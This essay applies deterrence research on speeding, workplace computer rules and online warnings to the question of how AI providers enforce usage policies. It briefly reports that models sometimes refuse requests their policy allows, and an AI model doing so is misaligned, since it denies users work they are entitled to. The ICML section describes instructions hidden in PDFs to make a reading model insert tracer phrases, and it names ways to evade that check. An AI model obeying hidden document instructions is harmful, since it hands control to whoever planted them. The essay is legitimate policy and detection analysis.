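One reason detection matters so little in Norway and so much in Ontario is the size of the change. At the average Norwegian risk of about 10 tickets per million kilometres of speeding, a driver who speeds along a given 100-metre stretch has about a one-in-a-million chance of a ticket there. An active camera makes a ticket almost certain for anyone above its threshold. If Elvik's estimate held far beyond the data, a 45% fall in speeding would take about 300 times as much detection, and a camera provides far more than that at one spot. The other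 reason is that drivers can see a camera, whereas hardly any driver could have noticed the yearly changes in Norway's national average, which never exceeded about 35%.

Drivers can see police patrols more easily than a national average, and the number of patrols can change sharply and suddenly. In February 2003, budget cuts forced Oregon to lay off 35% of the state troopers who patrolled its roads. DeAngelo and Hansen (2014), in *Life and Death in the Fast Lane*, found that troopers then issued far fewer tickets and that road deaths and injuries increased. The effects were strongest in fair weather and outside city limits, where state troopers do most of the policing. Because the budget, not a change in road safety, led to the layoffs, they probably caused the increase in deaths and injuries.

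Elvik has also estimated how more policing and higher fines would affect safety in Norway, where road crashes kill or seriously injure about 634 people each year. Roughly tripling police enforcement would prevent 113 of these casualties, while raising fines by 50% would prevent about three. Even after adjusting for the larger increase in policing, its estimated effect is more than ten times that of fines. According to Elvik, the extra policing would be worth its cost, but the higher fines would not.

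### Points and drink-driving penalties

A fine burdens a rich driver less than a poor one, but both can lose their licences. Under a demerit-point system, each violation adds points to a driver's record, and a driver with too many points loses the licence. AI providers that ban users for repeated violations apply a similar principle. SWOV's *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems* cites a meta-analysis of 24 studies in which crashes, deaths and injuries initially fell by 15% to 20%, but the improvement was no longer evident after a year and a half.

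According to SWOV, the effect does not last if the chance of detection is small or falls. When a government introduces a points system, drivers may at first expect to lose their licences soon. Months later, most have no points and conclude that the threat was smaller than it seemed. In Ottawa, by contrast, compliance at cameras was still improving in the fourth year, perhaps because drivers saw that a camera was there every time they passed it.

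Drink-driving is a harder test for penalties, because many offenders are dependent on alcohol. After the Netherlands substantially raised its penalties in 1992, drink-driving increased slightly, though the police also reduced enforcement at the time. The Australian state of New South Wales doubled its penalties in 1998, but neither drink-driving nor crashes fell. SWOV concludes that higher penalties for drink-driving are ineffective. It suggests two reasons besides dependence: drivers who have escaped detection for years see no reason to expect it, and some who have been arrested fall for the gambler's fallacy, assuming that their recent bad luck makes another stop less likely.

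The best evidence on the other side concerns drivers the police have already caught. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, studied drivers in Washington State, where the legal blood alcohol limit is 0.08% and harsher penalties begin at 0.15%. A driver who tests at 0.081% has drunk about as much as one who tests at 0.079%, but only the first is automatically over the limit. Hansen found that drivers just above 0.08% were up to two percentage points less likely to be caught drink-driving again, a reduction of 17%. Being just above 0.15% reduced repeat offences by about another percentage point, or 9%.

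The police had detected everyone in this comparison, so the difference must come from what happened afterwards. Some of it may be incapacitation, because the sanctions include suspending the driver's licence. But the result makes it hard to argue that severity never matters for drink-driving. Drivers who have lost a licence know what the penalty is like, while those who have never been arrested may not know that the legislature doubled it. Harsher penalties may therefore work better for specific deterrence than for general deterrence. This also fits the evidence from the Italian prisoners, who responded to a threat the state had made to each of them personally.

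### Compliance at very low risk

Drivers who break traffic laws in Norway run a very low risk of punishment. Elvik estimates that the authorities detect between one and 60 violations per million kilometres driven in violation of a traffic law, depending on the type of violation. The average for speeding is 10.6. For drivers going 11 to 16 km/h over the limit on faster roads, the figure was about 30 in 2022. A driver who covers 2,000 km a year at such speeds can expect about one ticket every 17 years.

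A driver who weighed only the time saved against the expected penalty would find speeding worthwhile. Driving 2,000 km at 95 km/h instead of 80 saves almost four hours. If a ticket costs $500, including the inconvenience, the expected penalty over that distance is $30, or about $8 for each hour saved. Yet about 63% of Norwegian traffic stayed within the speed limit in 2022.

Many of the other drivers exceed the limit only slightly, which makes the puzzle smaller. On roads with an 80 km/h limit, about half of the speeding traffic in 2019 was less than 5 km/h over, and the authorities rarely punish speeding by less than 6 km/h. Some drivers may be staying within what they think the police tolerate, which would be restrictive deterrence. But the same pattern could arise if people try to drive at about the limit and drift above it.

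Another possible explanation is that drivers overestimate the risk of being caught. In 2024 Elvik asked 1,000 licence holders about someone who drives 15 km/h over the limit every day on a road without cameras. Their answers implied that the police would catch this driver about once every three years on average. The true figure was closer to once every six or seven years. The median respondent also thought that Norway had 500 fixed speed cameras, when it had 295.

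Overestimating the risk of being caught helps deter speeding, but not enough. If the driver in the example believes the risk is 2.4 times as high as it is, the penalty he expects rises from $30 to $72, or about $18 for each hour saved. Many people would still pay that. The people who drove the most also had the most realistic view of the risk, presumably because they had sped more often without being caught. People who often misuse an AI model and get away with it may similarly learn that the risk is lower than they thought.

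People also seem slow to notice changes in enforcement. Between Elvik's surveys of 2010 and 2024, the actual risk of being caught approximately doubled for the driver in the question, while the perceived risk fell slightly. Elvik switched from telephone interviews to an online panel between the surveys, so the slight fall means little, but a doubling of perceived risk would have been hard to miss.

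Drivers do notice enforcement they can see. When asked what makes them think about checks, 42% chose seeing one, 34% hearing or reading about one, and 20% meeting someone who had been caught. Respondents could choose several answers, and 57% also said they rarely think about checks. Elvik therefore recommends visible and well-publicised checks at unpredictable times and places.

Drivers who know where the police are can behave well there and speed elsewhere. Van Lamoen (2026) reviews research on this problem for the New Zealand Police in *The use of marked vs unmarked road policing vehicles*. Visible enforcement slows traffic nearby, while enforcement that drivers cannot easily anticipate does more to reduce speeding and crashes over a wider area. Hidden enforcement also catches more people. In New Zealand, unmarked police SUVs issued 43% more infringement notices per day of operation than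 marked patrol cars. Van Lamoen suggests combining visible and hidden enforcement. Hidden enforcement can deter people only if they know it exists, and a driver pulled over by an unmarked car finds out immediately.

If most drivers rarely think about checks, much of their compliance must have other causes. Some drivers fear crashing, some think they ought to obey the law, and many drive at the speed of the cars around them or at their usual speed. Seat belt use in Norway shows that an established habit may need little enforcement. The authorities issued 54,094 fines for not wearing a belt in 2006 and only 2,763 in 2022, yet the share of people wearing belts rose from 91.4% to 97.8%. More than 90% of Norwegian cars now have seat belt reminders, so habit is not the whole explanation.

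The evidence from Ontario suggests that cameras do not easily create such a habit. Compliance at the Ottawa sites had risen for four years, to 87%, yet a quarter of drivers changed their behaviour within a week of the ban. After twelve weeks, compliance was still well above its level before the cameras, which might reflect some lasting habit or a decline that was still under way. In Toronto's school zones, speeding returned to its earlier level after the mobile cameras were removed.

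Norms, caution and habit may keep most drivers near the speed limit, while visible enforcement changes how closely they keep to it. That would explain why most vehicles at Toronto's former camera sites still obeyed the limit and only 2.9% exceeded it by 16 km/h or more. If so, a low rate of serious violations does not show that a low risk of detection is enough to deter people who want to commit them.

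### Where AI misuse differs from speeding

A speed camera photographs a number plate, which identifies a registered owner whom the state can fine. The owner can't escape the fine by registering another car. Unless the provider checks identities, an AI account may lead only to an email address and a payment method. Ontario's cameras deterred people with a fixed legal identity, so that result is better evidence about a company with a long-standing contract than about an anonymous fraudster.

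Speeding is also unusually easy to define. In Elvik's data, driving at 50.1 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is a violation, whatever the driver's reason. By contrast, a scammer and a company that trains its staff to recognise scams can send a model the same request for a convincing bank email. A city that lowers the speed at which its cameras issue tickets catches more people who really were speeding, whereas a provider that lowers its threshold for banning accounts may catch more scammers but will also ban more trainers. Making detection more certain is therefore harder for a provider, because each improvement also brings more false positives.

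Most speeding drivers do little to avoid detection beyond braking when they see a camera, but there are exceptions. *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%* (Wilson, 2026) includes a photograph of the Parkside Drive camera in April 2025, after someone had allegedly cut it down for the fourth time in recent months. A camera that is left intact measures speed as accurately in its fifth year as in its first. People who misuse AI models, however, can rephrase their requests, divide a task among several accounts and learn from each ban, so the detection rate can fall even if the provider changes nothing.

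Misusing a model can also bring larger gains than speeding. A speeding driver saves a few minutes, so a modest fine can outweigh the benefit once detection is likely. A successful fraud may earn thousands of dollars, and a ban that costs the fraudster $20 would not outweigh that even if it were certain. Casual misuse is closer to speeding. A student who asks for a harassing message about a classmate gains little and might well give up after a visible warning.

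Norwegian police see only a tiny part of the country's traffic, while a provider can run an automated check on every conversation on its own servers, so the Norwegian figures don't show how much misuse a provider could detect. But they do suggest that improving detection without telling anyone would do little more to deter ordinary users.

A provider would also struggle to collect evidence like Ontario's. Toronto could switch off its cameras and still measure speeds with other equipment. If a provider switched off the classifier that detects scams, its records would show fewer scams even if the real number hadn't changed. To test whether enforcement deters misuse, the provider would need to measure misuse in random samples of conversations, using the same method before and after enforcement changes. Anthropic's one-week check for violations of its election rules resembles the first half of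 such a study, but it didn't compare misuse under different levels of enforcement.

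## Whether users know the rules and believe they are enforced

Hardly anyone reads the contracts they accept online. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most who did read no more than a small part. In an earlier version of the study, which covered fewer companies, shoppers opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers. The median reader stayed on the page for 29 seconds, though the average licence was about 2,300 words long and would take most adults eight to ten minutes to read.

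Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that displaying a licence more prominently has little effect on how many people read it. The few shoppers who did read a licence were as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided as when they were fair.

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 participants to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern's post on a consumer law blog. They spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 93% agreed to them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. 98% of the participants missed these clauses. In a submission to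 Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) quotes one participant who found it "a hassle to deal with a massive amount of boring pages".

The software shoppers were spending their own money and still read less than the students, who may have cared less about the terms than people signing up for a service they need. It is therefore very unlikely that many users of an AI model have read its usage policy, which is usually a separate document from the terms they accept.

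### Knowing a rule without reading it

Failing to read the terms matters less when people can guess what they contain. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch chose clauses nobody would expect, so their result applies mainly to surprising rules, such as OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing, and hardly at all to the ban on scams.

*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that sellers be allowed to enforce an unexpected, unfavourable term only if they disclose it in a standard warning box, which could not include terms that people already expect. An AI provider could similarly show new users a short list of the rules they would be least likely to guess. This would help safety researchers and small businesses more than it would deter fraudsters, who already know that what they are doing is wrong.

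Users also learn the rules from the model's responses. A person who asks for a phishing email and gets a refusal learns something about the policy without reading it. But refusals are an unreliable guide, because models sometimes refuse requests that the policy allows and often help with forbidden projects when the request doesn't reveal the purpose. For example, a scammer who asks for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice will probably get one. A user who learns the rules this way may conclude that the provider permits anything the model will do.

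A warning is clearer when it names the rule, and other online services have run trials of such warnings. But a user can understand a rule and still think nobody enforces it.

### How people estimate the risk

People's sense of their risk of being caught can be far from the actual risk, as it was for Norwegian drivers. AI users have even less information to judge by, because they can't see a classifier the way a driver sees a police car. Published ban totals don't help much either, because they could include nearly every violator or only one in a hundred.

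Someone who breaks the rules gets better evidence of how often they are enforced. Suppose a user guesses that the provider punishes 10% of violations, and is about as confident as if he had seen one of ten violations punished. If he then breaks the rules 20 times without consequences, his estimate falls to about 3% (one punishment in 30 violations). If the provider instead punishes his first violation, his estimate rises to 18% (two in 11).

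A user with firmer beliefs would change his mind less. If his guess of 10% carried as much weight as 100 observed violations, 20 unpunished ones would lower it only to about 8%, and a single punishment would raise it only to about 11%. Early experience should therefore matter most to people who know little about enforcement, as is probably true of most users of a new AI service. The gambler's fallacy among arrested drink-drivers suggests that real people don't update their beliefs this consistently.

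If people learn in roughly this way, those who never misuse a model can overestimate the risk indefinitely, because they never test it. If the true risk is low, the threat is then weakest for the people who misuse the model most.

Slow enforcement weakens users' belief that the rules are enforced. If a provider spends three weeks investigating an account before closing it, the user may commit dozens of violations in the meantime and learn that nothing happens. Repeated refusals can have a similar effect. A user who gets 20 refusals and keeps the account may conclude that the provider notices violations but doesn't punish them.

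A provider could measure what its users believe about enforcement by adapting the question Elvik asked drivers. The provider would describe someone who uses the model to write scam messages every day and ask users how long that person would keep the account. Asking again after enforcement changes would show whether users noticed.

### Rules for computers at work

Employers' rules on computer use are the closest well-studied parallel to an AI provider's usage policy. Like a provider, an employer can monitor activity on its network and take away access. But an employee has a known identity, a salary to lose and colleagues who may hear about a punishment, so threats should deter employees more than anonymous users.

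Hensel and Kacprzak (2021), in *Curbing cyberloafing*, used a monitoring system to track cyberloafing, or personal internet use during working hours, among 230 employees for nine months. When the employer reminded staff that it could punish them, cyberloafing did not change significantly. When it actually punished some of the violators, cyberloafing fell by 41% among those it punished and by 24% among everyone else. Both effects lasted through the remaining three months of data.

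Hensel and Kacprzak think the reminder failed because employees had already broken the rules and got away with it. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic above, since a reminder adds little to months of experience. The punishments gave employees new evidence about enforcement. They had a stronger effect on unpunished employees who worked close to the punished ones in the organisation, presumably because those employees were more likely to hear about the punishments. AI users seldom learn about one another's bans, so a ban probably deters far fewer bystanders unless the provider publicises it.

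Shepherd and Mejias (2016), in *Nontechnical Deterrence Effects of Mild and Severe Internet Use Policy Reminders*, found that a reminder can work for a while. They studied about 200 office workers at a company in the American Midwest. One spring, a pop-up notice gently reminded everyone that the company's systems were for business only. A year later, a harsher notice mentioned that the IT department had been tracking web activity and that the company could restrict or revoke the computing privileges of people who abused the policy. This is close to what AI providers threaten. The table gives non-work websites as a share of all the clearly work-related and non-work sites that employees visited:

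| Time of measurement | Mild notice | Harsher notice |
|---|---|---|
| Five days before the notice | 55% | 72% |
| Two days after | 43% | 39% |
| Nine days after | 60% | 50% |
| Sixteen days after | 57% | 59% |

The mild notice's effect was no longer visible after nine days. The harsher notice had a larger effect that was also fading, but non-work browsing was still below its starting level after 16 days. It is unclear whether employees reacted to the mention of tracking or to the threat of losing access, because the harsher notice introduced both at once.

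The study had no control group, and each measurement covered only two hours on one Thursday morning. Non-work browsing before the notices differed by 17 percentage points between the two years, though the staff were almost the same, so it may vary a lot from day to day. Some of the fall from 72% could be a return to normal after an unusually idle morning.

Monitoring can also lose its effect. Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, found that internet monitoring reduced cyberloafing at first, partly by making employees more worried about sanctions, but the reduction had disappeared four months later. Monitoring also made employees less willing to help beyond their formal duties, and their reduced willingness to help the organisation persisted. An AI provider that advertises its surveillance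 could likewise lose some goodwill among honest users and improve other users' behaviour for only a few months.

These field studies are few and small, but they suggest that people respond to announcements mainly until experience contradicts them. The effect of punishments that colleagues can see seems to last longer, for at least three months.

### Surveys of employees

Most research on workplace computer rules relies on questionnaires. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 publications from 2000 to 2022, and 49 of them used only employees' self-reports. Only one, by Hensel and Kacprzak, examined whether an effect lasted.

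D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta surveyed 269 computer users in eight companies for *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (2009). Users who were more aware of security policies, training and computer monitoring tended to have less intention to misuse the systems, apparently because they expected sanctions to be more certain and more severe. Perceived severity mattered more than perceived certainty, which is the reverse of the usual finding about crime.

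Later reviews do not confirm that ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, Trang and Brendel (2019) combined 35 studies with about 10,500 participants to estimate how strongly employees' beliefs about formal sanctions correlate with compliance. After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.33 for certainty and 0.29 for severity, with overlapping margins of error. For swiftness it was 0.22, based on only four studies. A correlation of 0.33 means that differences in perceived certainty account for about 11% of the variation in compliance.

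An early version of another meta-analysis, *Seeing the forest and the trees* by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, covered 25 studies and found that rewards and punishments had a relatively weak link with compliance. Personal attitudes, norms and beliefs were more important. The expanded 2019 version put the effects of detection certainty and punishment severity between 0.30 and 0.50, which researchers in the field call medium. The newest meta-analysis, *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, draws on 183 studies. It found that self-control and a group's shared norms generally do more for compliance than formal controls. Formal controls may still help indirectly by shaping those norms.

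Trang and Brendel's comparison of malicious and other violations seems especially relevant to AI misuse. The correlation for severity was 0.40 for violations with a malicious or partly malicious motive, compared with 0.24 for other behaviour. This is weak evidence that harsh sanctions work well against people who mean harm, because only one study in the first group covered behaviour that was fully malicious by their definition. That study concerned software piracy, and office workers who copy programs are a poor guide to how professional fraudsters would respond to sanctions.

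Whether employees believe a threat also seems to depend on what they want to do. Ugrin and Pearson (2013) found that either the threat of dismissal or a detection system was enough to discourage people from viewing pornography or shopping at work. To discourage personal email and social networking, employers had to use both and actively enforce the rules. Perhaps few employees believe they would be dismissed for sending a personal email. AI users may similarly expect a ban for asking how to build a bomb, but not for generating a few fake reviews.

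The correlations call for caution even where the studies agree, because many of the studies measured what people said they intended to do, and people tend to overstate their own compliance. In a survey that Bakos and colleagues cite, 60% of students claimed to skim or read parts of a standard contract before agreeing to it. In the browsing data, only about 0.1% of shoppers opened one.

The correlations could also arise without any deterrence. Someone who breaks the rules every week and never gets caught will learn that the risk is low. In a survey, this person reports a low risk of being caught and many violations, while a colleague who has never broken a rule reports a high risk and no violations. In this case, the difference in behaviour caused the difference in beliefs. Trang and Brendel included only correlations, not experimental effects, so their estimates can't rule this out. The studies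 of web logs therefore deserve more weight, even though there are only a handful.

### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has measured how well people comply with a rule about AI use. Researchers who submit papers to the conference also review one another's work. For 2026, ICML had a conservative policy that banned reviewers from using language models, and a permissive one that let them use models to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred. ICML imposed the ban only on those who had chosen it or said either policy was fine, and it told each reviewer which policy to follow.

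Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers checked. They hid instructions in the PDF of every submitted paper, where a language model would read them but a person would not normally see them. The instructions asked the model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. Someone also inspected every flagged review by hand. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

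ICML deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model but did. It also removed 51 of these reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews broke the rule. The heaviest penalty applied to reciprocal reviewers, whom authors must nominate in return for having each paper reviewed. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reciprocal reviewers had broken the rule. The other 108 violators had no papers rejected for it.

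The 795 violations made up about 1% of all reviews, but this understates how often people broke the ban because the total includes reviews under the permissive policy. If half of all reviews had been subject to the ban, for example, the rate among them would have been about 2%. The hidden instructions also mainly caught people who gave the whole PDF to a model and copied its answer. Someone who rewrote the answer, or asked the model about one paragraph, could easily escape detection. Models that read the PDF also sometimes failed to follow the instructions, although most followed them more than 80% of the time in tests.

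These reviewers knew the rule, because they had agreed to it. ICML had also warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected, a serious loss for a researcher. The conference knew who they were, so they could not simply return under another name. If they weighed the consequences at all, they most likely did not expect anyone to notice. Some may also have thought that a little help from a model didn't count. Agarwal and colleagues make no judgement about the reviewers' intentions.

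Some reviewers may have agreed to the ban on language models for the sake of their own papers, without meaning to follow it. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could demand that nobody use a language model to review their papers only if they were willing to follow the same rule as reviewers. Many AI users are in a similar position when they accept a usage policy, since they must agree to it to get the service.

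ICML had no comparison group of reviewers who faced the same ban without penalties, so the low rate of detected violations is not evidence that the threat worked. Many reviewers had chosen the ban and may have complied because they agreed with it.

The hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, yet they still caught hundreds of people, who either had not heard about the method or did not bother to evade it. After 497 rejections, many more researchers will have heard about it, which should raise the risk they perceive. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), ICML organiser Nihar Shah defends hidden prompts as "viable and feasible", while a critic calls them a "poor mechanism".

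Publicizing a detection method makes it less effective when the method is easy to evade. A reviewer who knows about the hidden text can remove it from the PDF before giving the paper to a model. If ICML used the same method again and flagged fewer reviews, it could not tell how many reviewers had stopped using models and how many had learned to hide their use. An AI provider can reduce this problem by announcing how many scammers it bans without explaining how it finds them, although users who have never been caught may not believe the announcement applies to them.

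## Warnings, bans and takedowns on other online services

ICML and the employers in the workplace studies knew who they were threatening. A social network may know an abusive user only by a username, and that person can often return under another one. In this respect, many websites are more like AI services than workplaces are.

On these websites, too, warnings provide clearer evidence about deterrence than bans do. If abuse falls after a ban, the reason may be that the offenders are gone or have moved to a website that nobody is studying.

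### Warnings from strangers on Twitter

Yildirim, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, tested whether Twitter users would post less hate speech after hearing that someone they followed had been suspended. In July 2020 they identified 5,754 new accounts that had posted hateful words, and Twitter suspended 59 of them within two weeks. The researchers then selected 4,327 followers of 27 suspended accounts, all of whom had used hateful words in at least 3% of their recent tweets. They randomly assigned these followers to receive either no message or one of six public warnings that they might be suspended too.

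Before the experiment, about 7% of these users' tweets were hateful. A warning lowered this share by 0.7 percentage points over the following week, a reduction of about 10%. The effect had disappeared after a month, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings may reduce hate speech on Twitter, new study finds* (2021). A politely worded version, which acknowledged the user's right to express themselves, seemed to reduce hate speech by 15% to 20%, but the differences between the six warnings could have been due to chance.

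Several results are hard to explain by fear of punishment. The warnings that stressed what users would lose if they were suspended had the weakest effects, which were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Users with many followers had more to lose, but there was no sign that they responded more strongly, or that anonymous users responded less. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may just have made people think about their language. In 2020, Twitter tested a similar prompt that asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it, and 34% of them either reviewed the reply or didn't send it.

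The warnings came from private accounts that had about 100 followers and could not suspend anyone. An official warning might have worked better, though it might also have provoked a backlash. The researchers measured hate speech with a list of words, so a user who switched to insults not on the list would have appeared to use less hate speech.

### Warnings just before the act

The Twitter warnings arrived after people had posted something hateful, but a warning can also appear when someone is about to break a rule. To test such warnings, Jeremy Prichard and colleagues built a fitness website for young Australian men and placed fake advertisements on it.

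In *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues advertised a site offering "barely legal" pornography, which they used as a legal substitute for child sexual abuse material. Of the 419 people who tried to visit the site, a control group went straight to its entry page, where 27% turned back. The others first saw one of four warnings, and between 38% and 52% of them turned back, depending on the warning. The two most effective warnings said that the pornography might be illegal and that the police could trace the visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Warnings about harm to viewers or victims were less effective.

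The second advertisement promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman, and 528 people clicked on it (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*). Some of them then saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the warning as text and 38% of those who also saw a cartoon of a man being arrested. The difference between the two versions of the warning could easily be due to chance.

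These effects are much larger than the one on Twitter, perhaps partly because the visitors were not very committed to what they were doing. They had come to read about fitness and clicked on one advertisement. Those who clicked past the warning were more determined. About 79% of them went on to enter the site, compared with 64% of the control group members who reached the same page. The warning probably stopped many people who were already hesitating.

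The extra click may also explain part of the effect, since some impatient visitors will leave at any additional screen and neither experiment tested a neutral screen. In the first experiment, however, the best warning turned back 14 percentage points more people than the worst, although both added a click. If that difference is real, the wording mattered too. The second experiment's three groups were also very uneven, with 102, 177 and 249 members. Prichard and colleagues attribute this to their randomisation method, but random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce such uneven groups, so the assignment may not have worked as intended.

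CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime prevention programmes, rates warnings of this kind "Effective". They were effective at stopping people from entering one website, but the researchers did not track what anyone did afterwards. A man who turned back could have found similar pornography elsewhere within a minute.

*Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports less encouraging evidence from interviews with people who had gone on to offend. Most said they had never seen a message intended to deter them. Those who had seen one online closed the page or ignored it, and one recalled, "I carried on." The interviews show that some people read a warning, understand it and continue, but not that warnings never work, because anyone whom a warning had stopped for good would be missing from them.

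### Warnings to intruders

In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Sobesto and colleagues (2014) tested warnings on people who had just broken into a computer, and so had already committed an offence and shown some skill and persistence. They set up decoy computers for hackers to attack, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another, and some of these showed intruders a warning banner. They recorded 1,058 intrusions in the first experiment and 3,768 in the second.

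The banner shortened intruders' visits, a form of restrictive deterrence, but did not make them leave immediately or come back less often. The effect was weaker on high-bandwidth computers, which are presumably more useful to a hacker, so the warning seems to have mattered less when the intruder had more to gain.

Shorter visits are not necessarily less harmful. *David Maimon*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of the lead researcher, describes a later study in which the banner had no statistically significant effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed its file permissions. Intruders may also have left early to attack another machine, which the researchers could not see because they watched only their own decoys. According to START, a research consortium that helped to fund the work, Maimon thinks the original result applies to most computers but not to government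 or financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

### The nearest match to a chatbot warning

In the Twitter and pornography experiments, the warnings came from outsiders or an invented website. A Japanese company has tested warnings on users of its own app, Pigg Party, in a way that an AI provider could copy almost exactly. The app is popular with teenagers, and people use it to chat through cartoon avatars. Its rules forbid sharing contact details, arranging to meet and sending pictures of oneself, because adults use such exchanges to groom children for sexual abuse.

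*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of more than 24,000 users that the company ran from February to June 2022. A machine learning model examined who contacted whom and flagged up to 200 people a day who were likely to break the rules or be targeted by someone who did. An automated message told them that their behaviour resembled that of users who had been involved in trouble, and repeated the three rules. The model also flagged similar people in a control group, who received no message.

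The table compares the number of rule-breakers among those who received the message with the number in the control group. The company did not record users' sex, so the researchers used the sex of their avatars, which usually matched.

| Time since the message | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | 22% fewer | 11% fewer |
| Weeks 3–4 | 16% fewer | 8% more |
| Weeks 5–8 | 11% fewer | 1% more |
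| Weeks 9–12 | 14% fewer | 2% fewer |
| Weeks 13–16 | 5% fewer | 10% more |

The results for women are statistically significant for the first 12 weeks, which is far longer than the effect on Twitter lasted. None of the results for men are significant. The fall in the first two weeks might be real, but if so it didn't last.

The difference between women and men matters because some people who break the rules are also victims, such as a girl who sends a photograph to a man who has manipulated her. Women who received the message used the chat functions less at night, when most violations happen, and fewer of them became targets of other people's violations. Many of them were probably protecting themselves. Sexual predators are more often men, and Takano and colleagues conclude that hinting at the company's oversight may not be enough to stop likely offenders.

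Repeating the message did not help much. Women who received it a second time broke the rules less often for about four weeks, but a third message had no measurable effect. The women may have grown used to the messages, or those whom the model flagged three times may have been unusually persistent.

The trial resembles a chatbot warning because the company automatically sent the message to accounts that its own software had flagged. It also shares a weakness with most AI providers' data, since it counted only violations that the company's moderators detected. A user who responded to the message by hiding their behaviour better would have looked like a success. The message was gentler than most AI providers' warnings would be, because many recipients had done nothing wrong. It mentioned monitoring but did not threaten a ban.

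A chatbot warning also couldn't appeal to the safety of someone who asks a model to write a scam, which is part of what made this one work, because that person is in no danger from the scam. The results for men on Pigg Party are probably a better guide to such users than the results for women. The pornography experiments suggest that a blunter message about illegality or tracing, shown before the model answers, could deter more of those who are merely curious.

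### Closing communities and removing leaders

In 2015 Reddit, a website made up of thousands of discussion groups, closed several groups for harassment. They included r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and the racist group r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) analysed more than 100 million posts and comments to find out what the members did next. More of them than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the groups they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

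This is one of the largest effects in research on online moderation, but deterrence may explain little of it. Reddit closed the groups but left most members' accounts open, so those members could have kept posting the same insults elsewhere on the site. Some may have stopped because they feared losing their accounts, but others may have stopped because they had posted mainly to entertain an audience that had now dispersed. The researchers also took their list of hateful terms from the closed groups, so some of the decline may reflect those groups' slang falling out of use.

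The bigger gap in the evidence is what happened to the members who left Reddit. Yildirim and colleagues point out that a ban can reduce abuse on one platform without reducing it across the internet, because people may move to more radical websites. If the most committed members left, the remaining members would also look milder on average, though this would not explain a change in the same person's behaviour.

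In *Disrupting Hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023), two researchers at Facebook's parent company, Meta, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed known individual members of banned hate organisations. They compared changes in the behaviour of the organisations' audiences with changes among similar users. On average, the audiences viewed and produced less hateful content after the removals. The followers closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash at first, but their engagement with hateful content also declined over time.

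Facebook did not punish these followers, so any deterrence was general deterrence. A simpler explanation is that they had less to read and share once the organisers were gone. The data covered only Facebook, so it would not show whether followers continued on another platform.

Both cases involve social behaviour, and removing people disrupts social behaviour more easily than solitary behaviour. A fraudster who uses a chatbot alone doesn't lose an audience when the provider bans someone else, and may never hear about the ban. By contrast, earlier research cited by Takano and colleagues found that people on Pigg Party may break fewer rules after seeing the company close a friend's account.

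A hateful community can recover from an attempted takedown if its members want it to. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions a harassment forum that recovered within a few months after several technology companies tried to force it offline in late 2022.

### Police action against cyberattack services

The longest record of what happens after a takedown comes from the market for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month to customers who need no technical skill. Many are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

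Researchers can measure these attacks without relying on the police. Many attackers bounce their traffic off badly configured servers, so researchers run decoy servers that record the attempts. Most booters also publish a running total of their attacks as advertising. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues used both sources to study police actions up to early 2019. Vu and colleagues used these and other data to study two later rounds of seizures.

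| Action | Estimated fall in attacks | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | 6 weeks |
| US authorities seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear fall | None |

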